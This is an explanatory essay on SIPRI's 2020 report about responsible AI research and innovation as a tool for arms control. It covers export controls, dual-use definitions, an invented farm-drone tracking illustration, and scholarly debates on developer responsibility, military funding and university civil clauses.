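# SIPRI's 2020 report on responsible AI research and innovation for international peace and security

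## Why arms-control researchers turned to civilian AI laboratories, 2018 to 2020

In November 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*, by Vincent Boulanin, Kolja Brockmann and Luke Richards. The report examines how universities and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) could help to limit the dangers of its military use. It focuses on two existing tools, export controls and responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach in which researchers try to foresee the effects of their work on society, discuss them with others and adjust the work. The report has a place in the literature because it brought RRI from European science policy into arms control. SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) later ran a joint programme on the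 same idea, and the reading list on UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* page begins with the 2020 report.

### SIPRI and the three authors

SIPRI is an independent institute that has studied conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament since 1966. It uses open sources, and most people know it through its yearly figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear warheads. According to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2020* (2021), that year's spending data reached 3,210 media outlets in the week of their release.

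Richards, Brockmann and Boulanin came from two specialisms, according to their biographical notes of the time. Boulanin was a senior researcher on emerging military and security technologies, and Richards was a research assistant in the same field. Brockmann worked in SIPRI's programme on dual-use and arms trade control, which deals with the law and practice of controlling sales and transfers. Boulanin had already co-written two reports published in June 2020, one on human control over autonomous weapons and one on AI and the risk of nuclear war. Both dealt with what armed forces might do with AI, whereas the November report focused on the people who make the technology.

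### Why AI is awkward for arms control

Arms control means the rules, agreements and practices that limit or shape how weapons and military technology are developed, spread and used. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined how arms control applies to AI a few months before SIPRI did. UNIDIR's Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) give arms control four aims in *Modernizing Arms Control*. The first is stability, which means removing the incentive to strike first and lowering the risk of accidental war or escalation. The others are safety in military operations, compliance with international law, and efficacy, which means that states have enough reason to carry out the controls.

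Export controls, one of the older tools for this, are laws that require a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology abroad. They also apply to some transfers of knowledge. Much of what they cover is "dual-use", a term with two easily confused meanings.

In arms control, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. Object-recognition software, for example, can sort a family's holiday pictures or pick out vehicles in drone footage. Research ethicists use the term more broadly, for anything made for a good purpose that others can use for a harmful one, whether or not an army is involved. Speech synthesis is dual-use in this wider sense. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) describe a fake recording, spread in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, in which the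 pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. They call AI "inherently" dual-use because many if not most of its peaceful applications could be used for harm.

Export licensing can address the narrow kind of dual-use when the item is a machine tool, because officials can list a heavy physical object and stop it at a border. AI is largely software, and a trained model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Persi Paoli and colleagues accept that export controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce. They suggest controlling the physical parts of the industry (AI chips, the equipment for making them and the cloud infrastructure that runs on them) or particular applications, such as tools for manipulating audio and video.

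The other difficulty is that civilians develop most AI, so diplomats negotiating limits on it cannot necessarily learn how it works from their own defence ministries, as they can with a missile. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that by 2020 the private sector was in many cases replacing academia as the main source of outside technical knowledge. They wanted the arms-control community to meet experts from industry in their own forums.

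They also point to a problem that would remain even if every state behaved well. Theories of escalation assume that a person decides to escalate. But when officers rely on a system they do not fully understand, the software can behave unpredictably and worsen a crisis without anyone choosing to escalate.

The researchers did not give up on the older instruments. But they thought a single new treaty on military AI was unlikely in the near future, and in the short term they expected more from "softer" tools such as norms, standards and codes of conduct. They conceded that these tools can be hard to verify and enforce. RRI is among the softest of them, which made it seem available in 2020, though a sceptic might doubt for the same reason that it would restrain anyone.

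### Where responsible research and innovation came from

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) originally had nothing to do with weapons. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, trace the phrase back about a decade before their article. They trace the ideas behind it to older debates on the ethics of genome research and to science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other. The European Commission gave the term weight. In May 2011 Octavi Quintana, a Commission research director, opened a workshop in Brussels by asking the experts there to help define it. A week later, at the French embassy in London, Gilles Laroche, the head of the Commission's Science in Society programme, announced research funding and an expert group, committing the Commission to RRI before its definition was settled.

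Genetically modified crops had gone badly in Europe, and officials wanted to hear objections earlier. They also faced a general problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 as the dilemma of control. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet see what it will do, and by the time they can, investment and habit have made it hard to change. The Netherlands, for example, spent €300 million over 15 years on an electronic system for patient records. The government had to abandon it in 2011 after the senate rejected it over privacy questions that the designers had taken up far too late.

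That case comes from von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, which also contains the standard definition. René von Schomberg, an official in the Commission's research directorate writing in a personal capacity, defines RRI as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". Together they must work out whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

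In practice this comes down to four activities, and the two papers supply examples of most of them.

- Anticipate: think about possible effects before the work is far along. Britain's main funder of engineering research asked applicants in nanoscience to report the wider implications and risks of what they proposed.
- Reflect: question the purpose of the work as well as its side effects. Owen and colleagues put it as "why do it, who will benefit and how?"
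- Include others: bring in people from outside the laboratory. The Alzheimer's Society in Britain has a network of some 200 carers and people with dementia who help to set research priorities and sit on grant panels.
- Respond: change course in the light of what comes up. The chemicals company BASF had permission to grow a genetically modified potato in Europe, and decided in 2012, after long consultations with campaign groups, not to market it.

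The last of these matters most. Owen and colleagues note that anticipation, reflection and public deliberation were already established practices. RRI adds the demand that they change the direction of research and policy. Owen and colleagues were still wary of the concept. Few people would argue for irresponsible research, so the label is easy to accept, and they feared that officials might use it merely to make it easier to pursue goals already chosen.

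Von Schomberg also explains why responsibility has to be shared. Early in the eighteenth century, a Portuguese priest, Bartolomeu de Gusmão, told King John V that he had designed a flying machine, and warned that criminals could use it to flee abroad. The king gave Gusmão the sole right to perfect it and threatened anyone who copied it with death, so control meant deciding who could be trusted with the machine. Von Schomberg sees a similar approach in nuclear non-proliferation, where a few "responsible" governments keep the weapons and everyone else is supposed to abstain. Modern innovations, however, seldom have a single author. Many people make them, users put them to purposes the makers never imagined, and the harm is often unintended. AI in 2020 looked much more like these innovations than like Gusmão's machine.

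Von Schomberg's approach is an imperfect fit for international security. He uses the Treaty on European Union to decide which outcomes count as good, arguing that the treaty's aims have democratic backing. That works for a European research budget, but rival military powers share no such text. The failures he examines (modified soya, patient records, airport body scanners and asbestos) are also failures of civil policy, in which no adversary was trying to get ahead.

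### What the United Nations asked of scientists and companies

SIPRI's summary of the 2020 report starts with the United Nations in 2018. In May of that year, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a disarmament agenda in a speech at the University of Geneva. Sibylle Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, a section of SIPRI's 2019 yearbook, lists the agenda's three priorities: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; conventional arms; and new military technologies, under the heading of disarmament for future generations. Earlier secretaries-general had also pressed for disarmament, but Bauer counts the link to new technologies among the agenda's new features.

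The United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2018) recalls the scientists who organised against nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and the 1955 appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. It also credits scientists and engineers with practical work, such as finding ways to verify that nobody diverts civil nuclear or chemical plants to making weapons. It notes that engineers and entrepreneurs had recently warned against weapons that use AI, and that several companies had declared that their technology should serve only peaceful purposes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported these efforts and wanted industry and academia to have a larger role in policymaking.

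Guterres then committed his own office to working with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage "responsible innovation of science and technology", its peaceful application and the responsible dissemination of knowledge. The passage does not define responsible innovation, refer to the European literature or set out a procedure. SIPRI's summary goes further, crediting Guterres with identifying RRI as an approach by which academia, companies and governments could reduce the risks of new technologies. That is a fair reading of his intention, but Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards had to take the method from elsewhere.

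The agenda also had little backing from the great powers. Bauer describes the response of UN member states as largely positive, but of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only China mentioned the agenda in the general debate of the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year. This made a measure that laboratories and companies could begin on their own appealing.

### The debate by 2020

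Diplomats were already discussing AI and war, but they focused mostly on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. A growing number of states wanted a preventive ban, while others held that the existing laws of war were enough. All sides seemed to agree, in the words of a 2018 United Nations text, that humans must at a minimum have oversight of the use of force.

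In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, which Persi Paoli and colleagues considered the most significant multilateral achievement on AI up to then. The talks reached consensus, among other points, that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using them. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook still listed both among the agreed core. These principles are for states and commanders, and a doctoral student training an image classifier would find nothing in them to act on.

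Outside the diplomatic negotiations, companies, national agencies and international organisations were writing AI principles about qualities such as transparency, reliability and security. These principles did not focus mainly on war, and negotiators on military matters made little use of them. Persi Paoli and colleagues called such commitments an underused tool in international security discussions. In 2020, discussions of responsible AI were therefore largely separate from discussions of weapons, which included few AI developers.

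SIPRI published its report in time for a conference meant to bring such groups together. The German Federal Foreign Office held the conference, "2020. Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", online on 5 and 6 November 2020, with SIPRI as one of its thematic partners. More than 200 people attended SIPRI's session on the military use of AI, which Netta Goussac, an associate senior researcher at the institute, moderated. Speakers included the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, NATO, the aircraft maker Airbus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. They discussed how much familiar arms-control tools could achieve and what newer approaches to responsible development, diffusion and use could add.

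SIPRI published a second report for the same occasion, *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues (2020) took up a 2019 call by several EU member states for closer cooperation on AI in defence. They argue that the EU would gain politically, strategically and economically from common principles and standards, and propose expert discussions on legal compliance, ethics and technical safety. They wrote for governments that meant to use AI in their own forces, whereas Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards wrote for the arms-control community about how to approach the universities and companies where the technology originates.

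## What the report argues and recommends

In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues first discuss the risks of military AI and what arms control can do about them, then turn to civilian laboratories. They argue that responsible research and innovation (RRI) could reduce the humanitarian and strategic risks of military AI, and so help to achieve the aims of arms control.

### The risks and where they arise

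Humanitarian risks are the risks that military AI will harm civilians or lead to breaches of the laws of war, for example because a recognition system mistakes a tractor for a tank. Strategic risks are the risks that it will make war, escalation or an arms race more likely, for example because a warning system reports a missile launch that never happened. One error can create both kinds of risk, since a strike on a tractor just across a tense border kills a farmer and may also start a war.

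Part of the trouble is technical, and the 2020 report separately explains the "black box" problem. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even their developers often cannot tell why a system produced a given answer or when it will fail. The data can also be skewed, and Stanley-Lockman (2021) warns in *Emerging AI governance for international security* that biased predictions could lead armed forces to target the wrong people.

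The three SIPRI authors trace these risks to the development, diffusion and use of the technology, where diffusion means its spread to other states, armed groups or individuals. Stanley-Lockman, summarising SIPRI's work, writes that the risk of misuse begins before anyone decides to develop a system and continues through design, deployment and diffusion. The case for involving civilians depends on some of the risk arising before use, which is the stage that commanders and their lawyers oversee. The people who choose the training data and decide whether to publish the code often do so years earlier, with no military purpose in mind.

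Once a product is widely available, its maker's intentions can have little effect on how people use it. DJI, the leading commercial drone company, has publicly opposed any weaponisation of its products, yet fighters have used its drones on a massive scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues compared DJI's position with that of Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the Islamic State group about a decade earlier. They accept that people can use almost anything for violence, including machetes and cars. But they argue that AI is different because it lowers the skill some harmful acts require, lets people carry them out on a much larger scale and may create new ways of doing harm.

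### What arms control can do, and where it falls short

Arms control can in principle restrict the development, transfer and use of weapons, and older agreements already do. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop biological weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions on transfers of conventional arms, and the laws of war govern how soldiers use weapons. For AI, the equivalents would be limits on what states may build, licences for transfers, and rules on how much a human must decide.

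Conventional controls are harder to apply to AI. Stanley-Lockman argues that they work when a few states drive access and knowledge, or when the necessary inputs are scarce enough to monitor. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting both conditions, because few states can make them and none can do so without fissile material. Much of AI meets neither condition. By 2021, open-source datasets that anyone with an internet connection could download had already opened up whole areas of computer vision research.

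Tighter control of diffusion can also raise strategic risk, even when it lowers humanitarian risk by keeping dangerous technology out of some hands. In their later work, Boulanin and colleagues describe the dilemma over releasing advanced models and data openly. Open release may help malicious users and narrow the gap between armed forces, while restriction may aggravate tension with excluded countries and push them towards other threatening measures. The researchers find both outcomes plausible and see signs of each. For instance, when the United States restricted China's access to certain AI chips, China's responses included a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls.

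Export licensing and military legal review also come late. A licensing officer sees a product when someone wants to export it, and a military lawyer sees it when an army wants to field it. By then the expensive design choices are usually fixed, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma of control.

### Why responsible research and innovation might help

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) moves scrutiny to an earlier stage, when the design is still easy to change. According to Stanley-Lockman, the SIPRI report argues that preventing risks before they materialise could be a "partial antidote" to this century's arms-control problems. "Partial" seems right, because a laboratory can decline to build something or build it differently, but it cannot stop a government that has decided to do the work itself.

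RRI also does not require agreement on how to define the dangerous technology. Diplomats who want to limit a weapon must normally define it first, which is difficult when the same software can be used in a tractor or a missile. In 2025 Boulanin and colleagues cited the 2020 report when they called the approach "technology- and risk-agnostic", meaning that developers can use it on any AI system and for any type of risk. The drawback is that RRI guides how developers assess a project but does not settle what they should decide. Two careful laboratories could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same project, with no inspector to determine which was wrong.

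The 2020 report describes the knowledge that responsible research and innovation (RRI) requires in practice, how to carry it out and its possible outcomes. Members of a typical AI laboratory know what their software can do, but they lack the other knowledge needed to judge its dangers, which includes some idea of how armies and armed groups operate and what the law forbids them to do.

SIPRI's later discussions with experts show why assessing these risks takes more than one discipline. AI researchers tended to stress the new abilities a system gave an attacker, while specialists in the relevant field compared it with earlier technologies and were often less impressed. On biological weapons, for example, AI researchers typically worry that models make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain, whereas biosecurity experts point out that an attacker also needs intent, skill and money, and that past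 weapons programmes were neither easy nor cheap. Boulanin and colleagues call this "familiarity bias". A laboratory that consults only its own members will probably have the same bias.

The same 2025 work describes steps that a project team could follow: identify the risks and benefits of its work, estimate how likely and how large each one is, and then use the results to limit or guide the design. The tools can be ordinary. Stanley-Lockman mentions a set that Australian defence researchers and ethicists had recently produced: a checklist, a risk matrix and, for high-risk AI systems, a more formal documentation programme. A risk matrix plots the likelihood of each harm against its severity, so that a team can see which to deal with first. The documentation programme requires each party to register its involvement over the system's life, and Stanley-Lockman thinks it could work equally well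 for civilian projects.

After such a review, a team may carry on unchanged, redesign the system, restrict who receives it or abandon the work. At least one of the last three has to be a real possibility. Filling in the checklist after the grant is spent and the paper accepted does not reduce any risk.

### Building on AI ethics and export compliance

In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues focused on responsible AI initiatives and export-control compliance rather than proposing a new institution. They chose these two areas because researchers and companies already examine the consequences of their work there.

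Responsible AI initiatives are sets of principles, standards and projects meant to make AI ethical, safe or accountable. The 2020 report surveys notable examples and the principles they cite most often. These initiatives are useful for arms control mainly because they can reach developers who have never heard of a disarmament conference but may well have read their employer's AI principles. Some of their content is also relevant to arms control, since a system that people can understand and predict is less likely to surprise an officer in a crisis.

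But the principles are incomplete because they neglect war. Reliability is good in a medical scanner, for instance, but it also makes a tracking system a better weapon component, so a developer could fully satisfy that principle and increase the danger. Most of the principles are also voluntary. The neglect of war had not ended by 2025, when Boulanin and colleagues found that civil-society guidance rarely linked AI innovation explicitly to international peace and security, except on issues such as weapons.

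Export controls are legally binding, and their starting point is a question that AI ethics tends to leave out: who will receive the technology and what they will do with it. Organisations handle this through an internal compliance programme, which SIPRI's *Internal compliance and export control guidance documents for actors from academia* defines as an arrangement to ensure that an entity complies with dual-use and arms export controls. Typically, a named member of staff checks whether an item is on a control list, screens the recipient and the stated use, keeps records and trains colleagues. A university with such a programme already employs someone whose job includes considering military end-users.

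Compliance officers are a limited safeguard because their job is to determine whether a transfer needs a licence, not whether it is wise. The check usually begins when something is about to cross a border, so a sale to the country's own army may never trigger it. SIPRI has also said that the way multilateral standards apply to algorithms, training data and models is open to interpretation, so an officer can follow the procedure perfectly and still not know whether a transfer needs a licence.

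The 2020 report ends its assessment by looking for synergies between ethics review and compliance, which complement each other fairly well. Ethics reviewers can raise concerns early and about any project, but they seldom know much about military end-users. Compliance staff know about those users but see only part of the work, and see it late. If a university put both groups in the same meeting at the start of a project, each could make up for some of what the other misses. This would take little effort, which matters for a proposal that relies so heavily on goodwill.

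### The recommendations and the division of responsibility

SIPRI describes its 2020 recommendations as ways for the arms-control community to engage academia and the private sector in governing the risks of military AI by building on these initiatives and compliance systems. The recommendations fall into two sets.

- **Companies, research institutes and universities.** These bodies run the laboratories and the compliance offices, so they are the ones that can bring military risk into an existing ethics review, or bring an ethical question into an export check.
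- **States and regional organisations.** Governments write and enforce export law, and they fund much of the research. The European Union, the obvious regional example, both legislates on dual-use exports and pays for RRI.

The report has no separate set of recommendations for individual researchers. This fits the kind of responsibility involved, which is a duty to foresee risks, within reason, and reduce those they can, rather than blame for whatever a stranger later does with their work. Stanley-Lockman similarly describes responsible innovation as a shift from liability towards a broader accountability, and adds that no single person or body can manage the risk alone.

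Employers have to make it possible for researchers to fulfil this duty, because a doctoral student cannot organise a legal review or turn down a commercial partner on the university's behalf. States keep the tasks that only they can perform, such as granting licences, punishing illegal exports and being accountable for the conduct of their own forces. RRI does not remove ordinary legal liability. A researcher who sends controlled software abroad without a licence may have committed an offence, even after a careful ethics review.

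### An illustration: object tracking for farm drones

The following example is invented and does not come from the 2020 report. A group at a European university has built software that lets a small drone pick one cow out of a herd and follow it so that a vet can watch how it walks. A detector recognises cattle, a tracker keeps locating the chosen cow even after it passes behind a tree, and a flight program steers the drone to keep the cow in the centre of the picture. The group plans to put all the software online with its paper.

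It first invites two people with knowledge it lacks, a lawyer who works on armed conflict and a researcher who studies drone warfare. They are not worried about the detector, which only recognises cattle. A soldier would have more use for the tracker and the flight program, which are less specific to cattle. The tracker will follow anything the operator selects, including a person, and with the flight program it could guide a drone carrying explosives.

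The group then estimates the likelihood and scale of military reuse. Reuse is plausible, since Boulanin and colleagues note that states and armed groups have been very quick to exploit the tracking features of civilian drones, including farm drones. How much this release would add is less clear, because free tracking software already exists. The group tests its tracker against the free alternatives and finds it much better at recovering a target that has been out of sight. People under attack from a drone hide, so this feature matters most. The group has four realistic options.

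| Option | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything with a statement opposing military use | Very little, as DJI's experience suggests | Anyone can copy and adapt the software |
| Make the tracker work only on cattle | Casual reuse | A skilled programmer could remove the limit |
| Publish the paper and the detector, and share the rest only with farming partners | Easy copying of the complete system | A partner could leak it, or a rival could rebuild it from the paper |
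| Stop the project | Any contribution by this group | Others may build the same thing, and farmers lose a useful tool |

Meanwhile, the university's compliance officer runs an export-control check because a foreign drone manufacturer that supplies both farmers and its country's army has asked for a copy of the flight program. The officer finds none of the program's parts on the control lists. Under European rules, an unlisted item can still need a licence, for example if the exporter knows it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo, but this country is under no embargo. The officer concludes that the group doesn't need a licence to sell the program or to post the code online, as it first planned.

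So the export check would allow the two courses of action that worry the group most. The group decides to publish the paper and the cattle detector, but omits from the paper the details of how the tracker recovers a hidden target. It gives the tracker and the flight program only to its farming partners, under a contract that forbids them to share the software, and it turns the manufacturer down. It will review the decision in a year, because withholding the software will achieve little if equally good trackers are free by then.

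The group will probably get fewer citations because of this decision, and the university will lose a sale. If the university judges its staff only on citations and income, the next group will have good reason not to ask who else might want its work, so the duty cannot rest on researchers alone. If an army builds a similar weapon anyway, the group is not to blame. It would have failed in its duty only if it had posted the code without considering who else might want a drone that can follow a moving target.

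## How scholars responded and what they dispute

### Who cites the report

Few works from outside SIPRI cite the 2020 report. The clearest example is a March 2021 commentary by Stanley-Lockman, which cites it approvingly in one paragraph for the claim that risk arises throughout a technology's life, but does not test that claim. Stanley-Lockman then argues that responsible innovation in line with democratic values could give like-minded states an advantage over their competitors. This argument is in tension with arms control, which usually needs those competitors to take part. A robotics paper, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), cites the teaching material that SIPRI later produced with UNODA.

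Most of the relevant debate, in journals of AI ethics, research ethics and science studies, has not engaged with the report. Some of it reaches similar conclusions. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that safeguards have to start early in the research process because AI is so hard to govern. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2022), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, apply responsible research and innovation (RRI) to dual-use research. The first disagreement is over how much a developer owes people harmed by a use the developer never wanted.

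### Responsibility for unintended uses

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers do have some obligations. They do not cite the SIPRI report, and they exclude anyone who builds AI for security purposes from their argument. One of their cases is a battlefield assistant demonstrated by Palantir, a software company that sells mainly to armed forces. The assistant ran on a modified version of an open-source language model from EleutherAI, and they found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for combat.

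Their principle is that people are morally responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they neither intended nor foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame even if they refuse to think about where it will land. But suppose a villain has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. That person is not to blame if their breathing causes a death, because they could not have expected it.

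Trusilo and Danks argue that almost any developer of civilian AI can foresee its military use, because everyone in the field knows that armed forces and armed groups adapt civilian systems. They conclude that developers bear some responsibility for that use by default, but that developers can reduce it by taking precautions.

Trusilo and Danks answer the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for an assault by arguing that AI is different because it improves other technologies. Commercial flight technology, they say, can help a missile fly, but it cannot design a new missile or combine data from several sensors to choose a target. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) raise a similar objection about kitchen knives in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, which does not cite SIPRI's report either. They would spread responsibility along the chain from programmers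 and data trainers to companies and users. They think researchers should not be liable for everything their system might ever do, just as parents have only limited responsibility for their children.

The reply about hammers does not quite work. It is foreseeable that someone will hit a person with a hammer, so foreseeability cannot separate the two cases. And if the military use of nearly all AI is foreseeable, then under the principle the maker of a spelling checker has the same default responsibility as the maker of a drone that follows people. It seems to matter more how much a particular system adds to an attacker's abilities and how easily its maker could have reduced the danger.

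One precaution that Trusilo and Danks recommend is to test how much a system widens the range of people able to plan an attack. Testers would have panels of novices and experts, such as college students and experienced commanders, try the same system. Its developer would then know something specific about the system, rather than only that armies use AI.

Trusilo and Danks's other two precautions look weaker. The first is for developers to hide a watermark in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that investigators could trace a misused copy to its source. Trusilo and Danks knew of no such watermark, and it would help only if investigators could obtain the copy. The second is for companies to monitor their systems for conflict-related use and for governments to run a clearinghouse for reports. Trusilo and Danks dismiss worries about privacy because companies already make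 money from user data, but one intrusion does not justify another. Monitoring would also fail for a model that someone has downloaded and runs on a private computer.

The argument against relying on intent has since appeared in bioethics too. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects that debates about AI and biological research keep focusing on what researchers intended, although harm often arises later, as the work circulates and other people repurpose it.

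### Military use or serious harm

SIPRI's report uses "dual-use" in the narrow arms-control sense, based on military use. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the life sciences have a better test, "dual-use research of concern", which grew out of episodes that involved no army. In 2005 scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2012 others reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The scientists said the work would protect public health, while critics thought it created a pandemic risk for too little benefit. A freeze on US federal funding for such research lasted until 2017.

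Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a possible criterion: a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence, which excludes the kitchen knife. They rewrite for language models seven categories of worrying experiment that the US biosecurity advisory board listed in 2007. For example, work that undermines immunity becomes developing models that outpace the tools for detecting fake content, and work that changes which species a pathogen can infect becomes spreading cheap models that let more people carry out attacks. They conclude that research on powerful language models belongs in the category, though they do not want to prohibit it.

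A harm test has a clear advantage when the danger does not come from an army. Trusilo and Danks cite researchers at a drug company who used their own AI model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules existed only as computer designs, but the method would interest a terrorist as much as a defence ministry. Trusilo and Danks also doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between civilian and military AI.

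There is still a good case for asking about military use. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, an analysis of how AI spreads between civilian and defence research, argues that the question draws attention to applications with a decisive effect on human life, such as automated surveillance and weapons that engage selected targets. Sorting uses into beneficial and malicious ones could miss these applications, because an army rarely regards its own use of a targeting system as malicious. A threshold of large-scale harm could also miss a small weapon, such as a tracker that guides one drone to one person, even if thousands of soldiers use it.

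The biological categories also lose precision when applied to AI. In biology they identify particular kinds of experiment, but the rewritten versions seem to fit almost any capable language model, so they would not help a laboratory decide which projects need attention. Hähnel, in *Conceptualizing dual use*, argues that several factors combine to make something dual-use and proposes classifying the risks along three dimensions. A laboratory may not need such a detailed scheme and can instead ask who might use its work in war and how much harm anyone could do with it.

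### When the military pays for the research

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examine research funded by the US military, whereas discussions of misuse usually assume that someone diverts research from its original purpose. They cite SIPRI's figures on military spending but not its 2020 report.

The researchers started with 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's public grants database. The Department of Defense had issued 9,292 of these, and discarding files that were not PDFs left 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. To choose what to read closely, they made the collection searchable, grouped calls that recurred under nearly the same title, and sorted passages into 40 topics with a statistical model that finds words that tend to occur together. They present the results as indicative, so the study cannot show how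 common each pattern is.

Widder and colleagues mainly dispute the idea that "basic" research, done without a particular application in mind, has little to do with war. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a programme for university scientists, the Pentagon invites "blue sky" research but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also lists training students for the defence workforce among the call's aims. The Army, in a call addressed to historically Black colleges, asks for research on laser-based sensing and mentions its possible use in artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues argue that the "basic" label gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected with killing.

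The influence also runs from universities to the military. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. By 2024, the Pentagon was promoting AI in the mathematics, neuroscience and materials science sections of its Vannevar Bush call. Widder and colleagues call this exchange "mutual enlistment", in which academics work on military problems and the Pentagon adopts academic fashions.

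Opting out of military funding can be difficult where it is a large part of the budget. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research in Pittsburgh, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. Gururaja, who works there, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own research, though not this study. However, basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the department's research and development spending in 2022. Most of the money went to later stages, such as prototypes and operational systems.

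A call for proposals shows what an agency hopes to get, which may differ from what researchers deliver. Academics are practised at using a funder's vocabulary to describe work they already wanted to do. The authors accept that studying the contracts awarded would deepen their analysis. Their moral conclusion also depends on their opposition to American military dominance. A reader who believes that US deterrence keeps the peace could accept all their evidence and welcome what it shows.

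Even so, the study draws attention to the funder's plans, which a review of possible misuse can miss if the team asks only which strangers might abuse its software. RRI leaves room to discuss those plans because it involves asking who will benefit from the research, but the team has to be willing to put that question to the organisation that pays its salaries.

### Civil clauses and cooperation with the military

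Some universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, count more than 70 German universities and research institutions with such clauses. The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had taken part in the V2 rocket programme. Under its founding convention, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, likewise "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

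Altmann and colleagues argue for these clauses in a collection of essays that does not cite the SIPRI report. Their best argument is that without a university rule, each researcher has to decide alone whether to refuse military work, while grants and promotions increasingly reward those who accept it. A clause lets a junior scientist refuse without having to justify the decision to a head of department.

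They also argue that a civilian reputation makes international cooperation possible. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and the United States. John Ellis, a physicist who contributes an essay on CERN, recalls a promising meeting about collaboration that ended early after the hosts revealed they worked on military lasers. CERN cooperates with some institutes that also do military research, but only with their civilian staff, and fences separate those staff from the military researchers.

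Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments have been encouraging closer ties between civilian and military research. In early 2024 the European Commission called for more support for research with both aims, and the German research ministry proposed financial incentives for cooperation between civilian and military researchers. Supporters argue that keeping the two separate wastes useful results and that Europe needs the technology for its defence. Bavaria passed a law that year that pushes its universities to work with the armed forces and bans civil clauses, which commit universities to purely civilian research.

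A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and national academy considers the clauses too narrow to deal with dual-use research in general. It also warns that some may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal status. The committee prefers local ethics commissions that advise researchers case by case.

The first of these objections is hard to answer. Software for tracking a cow would comply with almost any civil clause because its purpose and funding are civilian, but the clause would not stop an armed group from downloading and using it. Jürgen Scheffran, a contributor to the collection, concedes that clauses cannot keep civilian research from having military relevance, though they can make deliberate military research harder. Clauses therefore address military funding better than diffusion. The collection does not compare universities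 with and without clauses, so it cannot show how much military research the clauses prevent.

Reviewing partners can address some problems that a clause does not cover. Since December 2024, the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium has reviewed its international collaborations. It reportedly stops or vetoes those that have dual-use potential and involve partners in countries it considers problematic on human rights or international law. *Europe and the world*, a comment on academic cooperation, also recommends checking the ethics and security of a partnership before signing an agreement. It calls for universities to develop this expertise themselves, partly to give governments less reason to intervene.

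A laboratory can refuse military work and still talk to soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that defence officials wrote the early rules for autonomous weapons with little technical help, and that armed forces worldwide say they lack AI expertise. A targeting model trained in forests, for example, may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Researchers who study such failures could help decide how armies test their systems and which uses to ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to human soldiers.

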